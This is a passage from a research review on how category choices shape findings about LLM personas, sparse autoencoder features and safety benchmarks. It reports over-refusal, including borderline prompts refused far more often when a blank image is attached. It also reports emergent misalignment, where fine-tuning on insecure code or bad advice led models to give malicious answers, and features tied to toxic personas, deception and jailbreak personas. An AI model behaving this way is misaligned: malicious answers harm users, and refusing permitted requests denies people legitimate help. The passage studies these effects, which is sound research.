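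They also repeated the whole procedure with 240 traits, computing each trait's vector from encouraging and discouraging prompts. To compare models, they measured how similarly the roles or traits lined up along each component:

| Component | Correlation between models, 275 roles | Correlation between models, 240 traits |
|---|---|---|
| First | above 0.92 | above 0.81 |
| Second | 0.89 for Qwen and Llama, below 0.61 with Gemma | at least 0.70 |
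| Third | 0.56 for Qwen and Llama, near zero with Gemma | above 0.72 |

In Qwen and Llama, the second component of the role list runs from collective roles such as *swarm* to individual ones such as *teenager*, but in Gemma it runs from informal to systematic roles. The third component is hard to interpret in any of the models. A researcher who used only roles might conclude that models share a single personality axis, while one who used only traits could reasonably report three.

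The first trait component has words like *calm*, *methodical* and *conscientious* at one end and *flippant*, *mercurial* and *bitter* at the other. Lu and colleagues take this as support for an assistant axis, since developers want assistants to have the first set of traits. The component could also be a general axis from desirable to undesirable traits. Desirability is a weaker explanation for the role component, because a role such as bard is not obviously undesirable.

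### What the assistant axis does

For their other experiments, Lu and colleagues computed the axis more directly by subtracting the average activation for fully played roles from the default activation. This axis had a cosine similarity of more than 0.71 with the first component at the middle layer of each model. That allows an angle of up to about 45°, so the two directions are related but may be far from identical. They worked equally well in interventions.

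Steering the models away from the assistant end made them more willing to take on other identities. For example, Qwen normally introduced itself as a language model when told to act as a debugger, but after steering it claimed to be a software developer called Alex Carter. Preventing activations from falling below a typical level along the axis reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that use a persona to get around safety training, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. But the axis leaves out differences that matter for safety. *Angel* and *demon* are about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon prompt led to more harmful answers.

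Lu and colleagues also found that their persona components accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in 18,777 ordinary chat replies, depending on the model. The rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the replies. Even the variance along the components need not all reflect personality, because it includes any differences in topic or style that lie along them.

The axis may partly predate the training that turns a model into a chatbot. In Gemma's base version, which has only learned to predict text, the first three components had similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the chat version. But the base model was reading replies that the chat version had written, so this shows that both versions represent the same text similarly and is weaker evidence that the base model already had the same personas. Steering provides stronger evidence. Base models steered with the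 chat version's axis more often completed prompts such as "My job is to" by describing supportive and professional roles like therapist or consultant.

### How the list shapes the axes

This is a mixed case, because the researchers chose the roles but the components came from the activations. All three models received the same list, so the high correlations between them don't rule out its influence. Repeating the analysis with traits is a better test, though the same language model helped write both the role and trait lists.

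A list affects the components because principal component analysis counts every entry. Suppose a model places four roles on a plane, with *analyst* at (1, 0), *poet* at (−1, 0), *teenager* at (0, 2) and *swarm* at (0, −2). The model separates the last two roles twice as far as the first two, so the vertical axis is the first component. Now add four near-synonyms of *analyst*, such as *reviewer* and *examiner*, and four of *poet*, and suppose that each has the same position as the original:

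| List | Variance along the analyst–poet axis | Variance along the teenager–swarm axis |
|---|---|---|
| Original four roles | 20% | 80% |
| With eight near-synonyms | 56% | 44% |

The first component is now the analyst–poet axis, although the model has not changed. The actual list contains similar groups. The five roles at the assistant end of Qwen's first component are *analyst*, *examiner*, *evaluator*, *reviewer* and *consultant*, and *swarm*, *hive* and *egregore* (a kind of group mind) are all at the collective end of its second.

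Splitting roles into full and partial versions probably also strengthened the assistant axis. Qwen had 463 vectors from 275 roles, so at least 188 roles appear twice. The two versions differ in whether the model still identified as an AI, which is close to what the axis is meant to measure. The split cannot fully explain the axis, because the traits were not split this way and still produced a similar first component.

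Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their list is probably incomplete, but argue that they captured important components because so few are needed. Four components explain 70% of the variance between roles in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. Near-synonyms weaken this argument because they lengthen a list without adding components. In the example above, the list can grow from four roles to 400 without needing more than two components.

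Other lists have produced different first components. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) analyzed 385 trait representations and found a first component related to intellectual competence (37% of the variance) and a second related to warmth (22%). These resemble the intellectual and social axes that psychologists found in 1968 from people's judgments of which trait words are similar. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) used a list that mixes behaviors, cultures and writing styles, including refusal, frustration, Chinese culture and emoji use. The first component from this list reflects how much a persona constrains behavior, the second reflects how strongly the model adopts an identity, and the third reflects style.

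These studies also used different models and methods, so the list may not be the only reason their results differ. Some of the axes may even be the same, in a different order. The first trait component that Lu and colleagues found in Llama runs from agreeable to antagonistic, which is close to the warmth component that came second with 385 traits. Near-synonyms can change the order, so researchers would do better to check whether two lists give the same set of leading components than whether the same one comes first.

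A list can also favor an axis by design. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) arranges 75 social roles from micro to macro and tests whether the difference between the two ends matches the first component. A match would show that the model represents the distinction, but not that it is a main axis of the model's roles in general, because choosing roles that vary in this way adds variance along the axis.

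### Clustering trait words without a theory

The Big Five also began with a list of words, which psychologists shortened by hand before looking for statistical factors. Bouguettaya and Stuart (2025), in *Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits*, tested whether a computer could derive a good alternative from 2,818 trait adjectives. They used a language model to turn each word into a vector that represents its meaning, then sorted the vectors into six clusters. The most coherent cluster contained words such as *unlovable*, *unattractive*, *incompetent* and *unintelligent*. The researchers note that basic features of the words seem to have driven the grouping.

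They then compared the clusters with the Big Five on a million Reddit comments. A single cluster of negative words accounted for more than 83% of the trait adjectives in most forums, so the clusters could hardly distinguish one forum from another. The Big Five was more informative. For example, words related to conscientiousness were most common in a forum about ADHD, and words related to neuroticism in one about marriage. A second set of clusters, based on how people used the adjectives on Reddit, did somewhat better than the first but worse than the Big Five.

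Bouguettaya and Stuart also measured how well each taxonomy fits 300 items from a personality questionnaire. The Big Five scored 0.312, the original clusters 0.308 and the Reddit clusters 0.297. They conclude that the Big Five has the best structure, but it beat the original clusters by only 0.004. The test also favors the Big Five, because they represented each trait with adjectives from the same family of questionnaires. When they clustered the 300 items directly, four of the Big Five traits reappeared but extraversion did not.

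The failure is probably due more to this method than to bottom-up taxonomies in general. Clustering puts each word in one group, but a trait like extraversion is an axis with opposite ends, so *outgoing* and *shy* may land in different clusters. The method also compares words by meaning, while questionnaires measure whether traits tend to occur in the same people. Bouguettaya and Stuart cite an earlier analysis of trait words that did recover extraversion, along with agreeableness and conscientiousness, but missed the other two. The traits a bottom-up method recovers evidently depend on the method as well as the list.

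### What personas are composed of

Principal components describe how personas differ without identifying the parts that make them up. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for these parts in Gemma-3-4B-IT. They compared the default assistant, four role-play personas (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and characters in stories that the model wrote. They filtered out most features, steered the model with the rest, and sorted those by effect. Some features changed the tone, others introduced a concept such as machinery, and a few made a persona behave like an assistant or mention being an AI.

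The personas shared many features with the assistant, while the stories shared very few. A feature that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of replies from the assistant and from every persona. In later layers, the personas became more distinct as they gained features for their own tone and subject matter. Danilov and colleagues conclude that a role-play persona keeps a core of the assistant and adds to it, whereas a story character lacks this core. They found similar results in Llama-3.1-8B.

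The contrast with stories is less certain than the overlap suggests. In two thirds of the examples, the assistant and the personas received the same emotional messages from users, and only the system prompt changed. The story prompts asked for a story in which a character expresses an emotion, so a feature for comforting the user is much less likely to be active there.

The number of personas on the list also affects which features pass the filter. The researchers discarded features that were active about equally often in all six categories. They measured evenness by entropy, scaled so that 1 is perfectly even, and set the cutoff at 0.95. A feature shared equally by the assistant and four personas but absent from stories scores ln 5/ln 6, or 0.90, so it remains. With eight personas, the same kind of feature would score ln 9/ln 10, or 0.954, and be removed. A longer list could therefore have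 eliminated much of the assistant core before the researchers looked for it.

The boundaries between personas also matter for deciding which entities in a language model would count as minds, if any do. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) consider this question in *Where is the Mind?* and treat persona-based views as serious candidates. If a persona is mostly the assistant with some features added, it is unclear whether to count it as a separate individual.

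### Persona features in emergent misalignment

Comparing a model before and after training can suggest a category missing from the list. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that training GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*) found the same effect after training GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance.

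To find out what had changed, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They measured each feature's average activation on 44 test prompts before and after the training, and kept 1,000 based on how much their activation had increased. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of these and selected the ten that caused the most misaligned answers without making the model incoherent. Steering the misaligned models in the opposite direction reduced their misalignment. The researchers interpreted the features only after these steps, by looking at the texts that activated them most.

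The feature with the strongest effect, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters and on prompts that try to get around safety training by assigning the model a persona. Several of the other nine features were related to sarcasm. The increase in the toxic persona feature's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones.

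Wang and colleagues did not start with a list of personas, so the evidence for this category is less circular than for a trait chosen in advance. But they did choose what counted as misalignment and used that definition to select features. They partly checked its influence by ranking the features again using only the training data, and the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. The second step, testing what each feature does, still required a known behavior to look for. They note that this was a fairly easy case because they already knew about the behavior and could detect it reliably.

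A more detailed list of behaviors also changed the result. With a single misalignment score, all the selected features seem to do the same thing. When the researchers scored several kinds of misbehavior separately, the toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal actions but not factual errors, while a sarcasm feature could produce factual errors. No single feature matched the pattern of misbehavior in any of the trained models.

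The persona category reappeared with other models and dictionaries. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared four open models before and after similar training. Features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation became more active, and features related to safety and the assistant's identity became less active. Steering with individual features caused misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models. The researchers also looked for web documents that were possible sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

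*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), a top-down study, reached a similar conclusion with stronger controls. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read identical replies after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as cautious, so the content of the replies could not explain the difference in activations. Nadaf computed a small set of directions for each of four subject areas. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap between these sets was 0.51, compared with less than 0.001 for random directions.

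Directions for writing style overlapped even more across subjects, at 0.80, so high overlap is not unique to personas. But the shared persona directions overlapped little with the shared directions for style (0.18) and topic (0.10). Nadaf computed the persona directions before any harmful training. Removing them from the activations during that training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

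Few of the trait directions above have passed so many tests. But the removal result may have a simpler explanation. The model also failed to learn the narrow behavior that the training data were meant to teach, so removing the persona directions may have kept it from learning much from those data at all, leaving nothing to generalize. The experiment covers only one model, and Nadaf extracted the directions after that model had learned to be an assistant, so they may not come from its original training on text.

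## Features learned without labels

A sparse autoencoder, such as the one used to find the "toxic persona" feature, learns from a model's activations on ordinary text instead of from labeled behaviors.

For an activation *h*, the network computes a strength *z*ᵢ for each feature, then adds up the features' directions *d*ᵢ in those proportions to get a reconstruction *ĥ*:

*z* = ReLU(*Wh* + *b*)  and  *ĥ* = *c* + Σ *z*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

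ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets a feature be completely off. Training adjusts *W*, *b*, *c* and the directions to minimize the average of

|*h* − *ĥ*|² + λ Σ *z*ᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty with weight λ. The directions normally have length 1, because otherwise the network could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest strengths for each token.

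A dictionary forms because activations contain recurring patterns. If text about chemistry tends to shift them in a particular direction, a feature along that direction reduces the error on all such text but adds a small penalty. The dictionary leaves out patterns that are too rare or weak for the reduction in error to outweigh the penalty.

### Categories nobody listed

The best argument for sparse autoencoders is that they can find categories nobody thought to list. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews a demonstration in which Templeton and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with up to 33.5 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. Some features seemed to respond to code vulnerabilities, sycophancy, deception or power-seeking, and setting their strengths to chosen values changed the model's outputs in corresponding ways. But Templeton and colleagues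 picked successful examples and tuned the strengths by hand, so the demonstration doesn't establish how reliably the features detect these concepts.

When researchers already know which category they want, labels usually work better. Shi and colleagues also review a comparison on 500 named concepts, in which probes and difference-in-means directions detected the concepts better than sparse autoencoder features did. Sparse autoencoders can still help with discovery, because researchers can't train a probe for a category they haven't thought of. *Concept frustration* (2026) proposes a way to look for missing categories. If a human list of concepts leaves out information that matters for a task, the relationships among the listed concepts can become contradictory, and comparing the list with unlabeled features can expose this.

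### Choices that remain

Researchers still choose the training text, the layer, the size of the dictionary and how many features can be active at once. The text matters because a dictionary describes the model's activations only on the kind of text it was trained on. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, applied a dictionary trained on English web pages to French Wikipedia. A feature for French loan words, which was rarely active on the English pages, was active across much of the French text.

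The layer and token chosen determine which stage of processing the features describe. Joad and colleagues' refusal study examined the token just before the reply. They note that this captures the model's state when it is about to answer, and that features responding to the request itself may appear earlier.

Sparsity affects how completely a feature covers its category. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) searched hundreds of dictionaries, most of them for Gemma-2-2B, for features that identify a word's first letter. In dictionaries with few active features per token, the letter features were rarely wrong but missed many words. In dictionaries with more active features per token, the letter features caught more words but made more false detections. No dictionary's letter features performed as well as a probe trained with labels.

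### Feature splitting

As a dictionary grows, several narrow features often replace a broad one, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, one of the Gemma dictionaries has separate features for words that start with lowercase "l" and uppercase "L" instead of a single feature for both. A probe that uses both features detects L words much better than a probe that uses only one. Chanin and colleagues consider this kind of split harmless because both features are easy to recognize.

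A feature can also split when there is no finer structure to discover. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a model that represents three colors and three shapes. A dictionary needs only six features to describe every colored shape, but a larger one may learn all nine combinations instead. Suppose the directions for "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and have length 1. With separate features, a blue square needs a strength of 1 on each, for a penalty of 2λ. A single "blue square" feature along the diagonal needs a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The reconstruction is the same, so the combined feature gives a lower loss even though it contains no new information.

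Shi and colleagues describe an even simpler case from Makelov and colleagues, in which the data formed two round clusters in 100 dimensions. Two features should have been enough, but a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed features had a lower total loss than the best dictionary of two over a wide range of penalty weights. Finding many narrow features for a behavior is therefore weak evidence that the model divides the behavior that finely.

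### Feature absorption

In feature absorption, a broad feature survives but stays silent on some of the cases it should cover. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "the word short" as perpendicular directions of length 1. "Short" is 5% of the tokens, and other S words are 20%. A dictionary could keep the two properties separate, or it could build "starts with S" into the direction of the "short" feature:

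| | Penalty with separate features | Penalty with absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Other S words | 1 | 1 |
| "Short" | 2 | 1.41 |
| Average over all tokens | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct these activations perfectly, so the objective favors absorption. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by training a small autoencoder on artificial data with the same frequencies. The autoencoder learned the absorbed solution when the rarer property occurred only alongside the common one, but it recovered both properties when they were independent.

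They also found a real case of absorption in Gemma-2-2B. One feature detects words that start with S fairly well, but it is inactive on "short", where a feature for that word is active instead. The "short" feature's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a probe for S words, about a fifth of the main S feature's. But it activates about five times as strongly on that token, so it contributes about as much S information. Ablating it sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter, but ablating only the part of its direction that doesn't lie along the S probe had no significant effect. They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, more often in larger and sparser ones.

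Absorption could lead researchers to infer specialized mechanisms that a model doesn't have. Suppose a model represents harm the same way in all harmful requests, but a dictionary's drug feature absorbs the general harm feature on requests about drugs. The general feature will then be inactive on those requests, and the drug feature will be active only on them. A researcher who compares active features across topics could conclude that the model handles requests about drugs through a separate mechanism.

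### The search for basic units

Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the model's true features. Leask and colleagues tested this by checking whether dictionaries contain canonical units, a unique and complete set of features that cannot be broken down further. They compared eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

Leask and colleagues' first method, stitching, moves features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If a feature's direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller GPT-2 dictionary, adding it usually improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been missing that information. Adding a feature with a closer match usually made the reconstruction worse because it duplicated information already in the dictionary. They therefore used such features to replace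 their counterparts in the smaller dictionary. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close match among the 768 in the smallest. Some features in larger dictionaries resembled several features in smaller ones, which suggests that they were combinations of those features.

To break features down further, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the feature directions of the first. This meta-SAE learned 2,304 parts from 49,152 directions and used about four parts per direction. The feature for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The parts closely resembled features from an ordinary SAE of similar size. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from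 five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

The stitching results are good evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete, but the evidence that large-dictionary features are combinations is weaker. The meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in the feature directions, and the wrong options in the multiple-choice test were random features, which are easy to rule out. Shi and colleagues add that the method breaks down the dictionary's weights without testing activations or interventions. The parts it finds also depend on the size of the meta-SAE, so there is no more reason to treat them as basic units than the features they came from.

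Dictionaries of the same size match each other much more closely. Leask and colleagues trained two dictionaries of 3,072 features from different random starting points, and 94% of the features in one matched a feature in the other with a similarity of at least 0.7.

### Which features the objective favors

Dorrell's theory explains why dictionaries keep changing as they get larger. In an optimal dictionary, no small adjustment can lower the loss, so a feature can never be active only when another one is. "Labrador" and "dog" therefore can't both be features in their ordinary senses, because every labrador is a dog.

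A dictionary can avoid the conflict by splitting "dog" into breeds, or by absorption, which turns "dog" into "dog of no listed breed". Both replace a hierarchy with mutually exclusive categories, which the objective favors if each category is active less than half the time. The objective also favors properties that vary independently, like color and shape.

If the dictionary is large enough, features keep splitting until each data point has its own, except that points in the same direction from a common center share one. As with the blue square, this happens because one feature aimed directly at a data point incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two that add up to it. Larger dictionaries therefore don't get closer to a natural list of categories.

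Many behavior taxonomies are hierarchies, with fraud listed under crime, for example. If a dictionary has features for fraud and theft but none for crime in general, the model may still represent the general category. Dorrell likewise argues that feature splitting is not evidence that networks lack hierarchies.

Dorrell tested the theory on a dictionary for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and found no violations of its conditions among 14 million pairs of features on the kind of text used in training. Violations appeared on French, German and code, and became more common as Dorrell applied the dictionary to layers farther from layer 8. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and they describe an idealized dictionary without the limits of a real encoder, so they can't be used to predict exactly which features a given dictionary will contain.

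### When the list may be wrong

A dictionary can also score badly because researchers compare it with the wrong categories. Absorption rates count the cases that a labeled probe detects and a feature misses. Shi and colleagues point out that this measures dictionaries against human-chosen concepts rather than the model's own units. They also argue that small dictionaries often merge properties that tend to occur together. If the model merges them too, the dictionary describes the model correctly even though it doesn't match the human list.

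*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2026) defines a concept as a set of examples. Under this definition, the examples that activate a feature form a concept even if no human word describes them. Whether a feature mixes several concepts then depends on the vocabulary researchers use, and apparent feature absorption can be an overlap between the model's own concepts.

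The argument is convincing as a warning about scores, but it doesn't account for the "short" example. The ablations there showed that the model used the component along the S probe to identify the first letter, so the dictionary's S feature did fail to capture information the model used. Researchers rarely have comparable evidence for categories such as deception or types of harm, so when a feature doesn't match a label in those cases, either could be wrong.

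The scoring rule can also penalize features for splitting a concept, even when the split is harmless. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) includes a test that matches each human-labeled concept to its best single feature using F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If two features divide a concept exactly in half, each has 100% precision and 50% recall, so the best match scores 0.67. With four equal parts, it scores 0.40. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) compares the number of features with the ideal number of concepts for a layer. This makes the problem explicit, but nobody knows the ideal number for a real model.

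### How labels return

Researchers usually need labels to decide which features to study, even if training uses none. In the refusal study, for example, the choice of refused and answered prompts determined which features Joad and colleagues interpreted.

To name the features, they gave GPT-4 the 20 prompts that activated each one most, with the most strongly activating words in brackets. GPT-4 then sorted the features into at most four groups and revised each name to fit its group. The researchers repeated this on a mixture of four datasets and on individual categories:

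| Feature | Prompts used for naming | Name |
|---|---|---|
| 550 | all four datasets | commissioned public-harm communications |
| 550 | CoCoNot | unsupported modality request |
| 7137 | all four datasets | missing-input or external-content requests |
| 7137 | SorryBench, crimes | malware and doxxing requests |
| 7137 | CoCoNot, unsupported requests | translate or transcribe attached media |

Joad and colleagues conclude that these features depend on context rather than detecting one fixed category. But naming features by their 20 most activating prompts would produce much of this pattern even if each feature did detect a fixed category. If every prompt in a dataset is about crime, a feature's top 20 prompts will be about crime, even if it responds far more strongly to something else. Comparing each feature's strength across the datasets would show whether it responds to both subjects or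 whether one of its names only reflects the prompts that were sampled.

Their conclusion could still be right, since some features respond to very different things in different texts. Dorrell found one that responds to islands and beaches on web pages and to nested indentation in code.

A convincing name also does not show that a feature is meaningful. Shi and colleagues report that in the BERT experiment where annotators' interpretations changed with the dataset, the annotators found a common pattern in the most activating sentences for 80% of the model's own neurons and 82% of random directions, compared with 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences. Sparse autoencoders with directions frozen at, or kept close to, random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones when a language model judged how well descriptions predicted their features' activity (0.87 against 0.90).

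Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, object that such names describe when a feature is active but not what it changes. They used the model's weights to calculate which output words each feature promotes. In two Gemma models, about a quarter of features promoted a coherent group of words, such as "freezer", "ice" and "cold". In 88% to 100% of pairs tested on Gemma and Llama, removing such a feature changed the score of its top word more than removing a comparison feature did. This is better evidence for a name than a list of activating texts, although the share of coherent features depends on cutoffs that Liu and Deng chose. The remaining features may do something that a name based on subject matter can't describe.

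### Real units or useful tools

Researchers who think dictionaries find real units can point to the features that recur across training runs. In work by Gerasimov and colleagues, reviewed by Shi and colleagues, these features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text, while the unstable ones mostly responded to rare surface patterns. Trained directions were also much better than random ones at controlling how a model identifies the indirect object of a sentence, so at least some of what a dictionary learns matters to the model's computation.

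Leask and colleagues favor treating dictionaries as tools, and advise researchers to try several sizes and use whichever works best for the task. An experiment by Marks and colleagues, also described in Shi and colleagues' survey, supports this approach. Marks's team trained a classifier to predict people's professions from data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. A person then reviewed the 67 features most important to the classifier and removed the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on the group where the classifier did worst rose from 24% to 76%, while removing 55 random features changed nothing. The dictionary didn't have to be complete or consist of basic units to be useful, but a person still had to decide which features were relevant.

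The evidence supports the view that many features capture real patterns in the activations, but that the boundaries between features depend partly on the dictionary size and the sparsity penalty. When features are learned without labels, nobody writes the categories in advance, but those categories may still not match the divisions in the model's behavior, and the names researchers give them may not describe them accurately on other text.

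## Category lists in safety evaluations

Researchers who score only a model's outputs also depend on where their categories begin and end. They usually sort test prompts into categories, measure how often a model fails in each, and average the results. Suppose model A fails 2% of prompts about violence and 20% of prompts about fraud, while model B fails 10% of each. If a new list divides one of these categories into three and the failure rates stay the same, the averages become:

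| Categories on the list | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Violence, fraud | 11% | 10% |
| Three kinds of violence, fraud | 6.5% | 10% |
| Violence, three kinds of fraud | 15.5% | 10% |

B looks safer on the original list, but A looks safer once violence counts three times. If violence has a share *w* of the total weight, then in percentage points

A's score − B's score = 2*w* + 20(1 − *w*) − 10 = 10 − 18*w*

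so A looks safer whenever violence has more than 5/9 (56%) of the weight. Averaging over prompts instead of categories doesn't help, because a category with more prompts then gets more weight. The order is secure only if one model does at least as well as the other in every category.

The ranking of real models can change in the same way. In Li and colleagues' refusal study, GPT-4o refused 100% of prompts about indiscriminate weapons and 42% of those about defamation, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 50% and 91%. The models average 71% and 70.5% over the two topics. If the weapons category were split into chemical and biological weapons, with the same refusal rates for each, GPT-4o would have the higher average, 81% to 64%. If defamation were split in two instead, Sonnet 4.6 would have the higher average, 77% to 61%.

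### Three hazard lists

AILuminate is a chatbot safety test from MLCommons, a nonprofit whose board includes companies and academics. A working group open to anyone, but made up mostly of researchers and engineers, chose the 12 hazards in version 1.0 by consensus (Ghosh, Luger et al., *AILuminate*, 2025). A chatbot's score is the percentage of its replies that violate the rules for any hazard. Its grade depends on how that score compares with a reference rate, the worse score of the two best small open models. A chatbot earns "Very Good" if its score is at most half the reference rate, and "Poor" if it is at least three times that rate. Each hazard has its own reference rate, so a chatbot that fails 2% of prompts gets "Very Good" on a hazard where the reference rate is 4%, but "Poor" where it is 0.5%.

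*AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) takes its categories from eight government regulations and 16 company policies. The list, called AIR 2024, has four levels, from four broad areas to 314 specific risks. The main score is the share of prompts a model refuses.

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), which supplied four of the categories in Joad and colleagues' refusal study, merged the categories of ten existing datasets and used GPT-4 to sort their prompts into the merged list. Four of the researchers reviewed the prompts that fit nowhere and revised the list until they agreed it needed no more changes. The existing datasets had less than a third as many prompts about self-harm as about fraud, so the new benchmark has the same number for every topic.

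| | AILuminate 1.0 | AIR-Bench 2024 | SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the list | consensus of a working group | regulations and company policies | ten earlier datasets |
| Categories at the finest level | 12 | 314 | 44 |
| Prompts | 12,000 | 5,694 | 440 |
| Prompts per category | 1,000 | about 18 | 10 |

Giving every category the same number of prompts removes one imbalance, but a topic's weight still depends on how the list is divided into categories. AILuminate groups specialized advice on elections, finance, health and law into one hazard category, which counts for 8% of the total. If each subject had its own category, advice would count for 27%. In SORRY-Bench, advice counts for 11%.

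Zeng and colleagues' results show how much a score can depend on which categories researchers select from the same test. Claude 3 Sonnet refused 89% of all the prompts, the highest overall rate among 22 models. On the 11 categories that correspond to "unacceptable" or "high-risk" uses in the EU's AI Act, the Claude 3 models refused an average of about 71%. On most of the 31 categories in Anthropic's own usage policy, they refused more than 90%. All three figures are accurate, but a regulator and a customer could draw very different conclusions from them. The first figure covers only Sonnet and the other two cover the whole Claude 3 family, so part of the difference may come from the other models.

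### Do the categories measure different things?

If models that fail more often on assault also fail more often on kidnapping, listing the two as separate categories mostly gives violence more weight in the evaluation. Factor analysis can test for this, using a table of failure rates with a row for each model and a column for each category. A list would fit the data well if failure rates for categories under the same parent category depended on the same factor.

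One large factor will probably appear whatever list is used, because models differ so much in overall caution. In AIR-Bench, average refusal rates ranged from 15% to 89%, and a model that refuses almost everything will have a high refusal rate in every category. Researchers would learn more by testing whether the categories still form groups after removing this factor, much as Park and colleagues removed the general harm direction before studying specific harms.

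The published benchmarks have limited data for such a test. AIR-Bench covers 22 models, so scores on its 45 third-level categories can vary in at most 21 independent ways. SORRY-Bench covers more than 50 models but has only ten prompts per topic, so a model's measured failure rate on a topic has a standard error of 16 percentage points when the true rate is 50%. Much of the variation between topics could therefore be noise. With AILuminate's 1,000 prompts per hazard, this error would be less than two points, although Ghosh and colleagues consider mistakes by the automatic judge a larger source of uncertainty.

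Li and colleagues found five clusters among 14 topics. A topic alone in its cluster would count for 7% of a score that weights topics equally, but 20% of one that weights clusters equally.

### What the lists leave out

A long list of categories can still omit many risks. Zeng and colleagues found that SALAD-Bench's 66 categories cover only 32 of the 45 risks at the third level of their own list, and that HarmBench covers 12. Neither benchmark covers automated decision-making, such as judging whether someone qualifies for a loan, although regulators in the EU, the US and China all mention it.

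Each method of writing a list misses some risks. Regulations and company policies mostly describe risks that institutions have already recognized, and *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that AIR 2024 does not specify what risks might emerge outside them. Xie and colleagues could find new categories in existing prompts, but not a harm that all ten datasets had missed. AILuminate leaves out bias and expert attackers, among other things. Leaving out expert attackers matters a great deal, because Ghosh and colleagues report a preliminary experiment in which automatically refining prompts raised their success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps.

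Lists of topics also leave out the form of a request. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, tested this by attaching a blank image to harmless prompts without changing the text. They used neutral prompts and borderline ones, which sound harmful but aren't:

| Refusals without → with a blank image | Neutral prompts | Borderline prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% → 2% | 12% → 63% |
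| GPT-4o mini | 2% → 2% | 12% → 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% → 14% | 11% → 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% → 2% | 16% → 13% |

Researchers who tested only neutral prompts would have missed most of the effect. The image also changes the models' ranking. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused slightly more borderline prompts than any other model when there was no image, but far fewer than any other when there was one.

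The researchers then discovered that their sample covered only deception and harassment, two of the ten categories in the source, because they had taken the first 100 borderline prompts from a file sorted by category. They repeated the test with 30 prompts from each category and concluded that the negative effect was spread across topics and was larger than they had first measured.

### Outcome categories

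Researchers also need categories for replies, and the three benchmarks treat the same reply differently. AILuminate accepts advice that comes with a suitable disclaimer. SORRY-Bench counts a reply that substantially helps with an unsafe request as compliance, whatever warnings it includes, and AIR-Bench has a similar rule about ethical disclaimers. SORRY-Bench counts a reply that neither refuses nor helps as a refusal. AIR-Bench gives such a reply half a point, but its main score includes only full points, so the reply counts against the model.

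Suppose a model gives 100 replies to requests for legal advice: 50 explicit refusals, 20 that change the subject, 20 that answer with a disclaimer and 10 that simply answer. Applying these general rules gives:

| Benchmark rules | Replies that count against the model | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | plain answers | 10% |
| SORRY-Bench | plain answers, answers with disclaimers | 30% |
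| AIR-Bench | everything except explicit refusals | 50% |

AIR-Bench adapts its judge's instructions to each category, so the instructions may be more lenient about disclaimers in some categories than in others. None of these rules is unreasonable. One reason to use different outcome rules for different hazards is that a disclaimer probably makes legal advice safer but does little to make bomb-making instructions safer.

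In the blank-image experiment, a refusal rate would also combine any replies that object to the topic with any that complain that the image is blank, although a developer would need to fix these problems differently.

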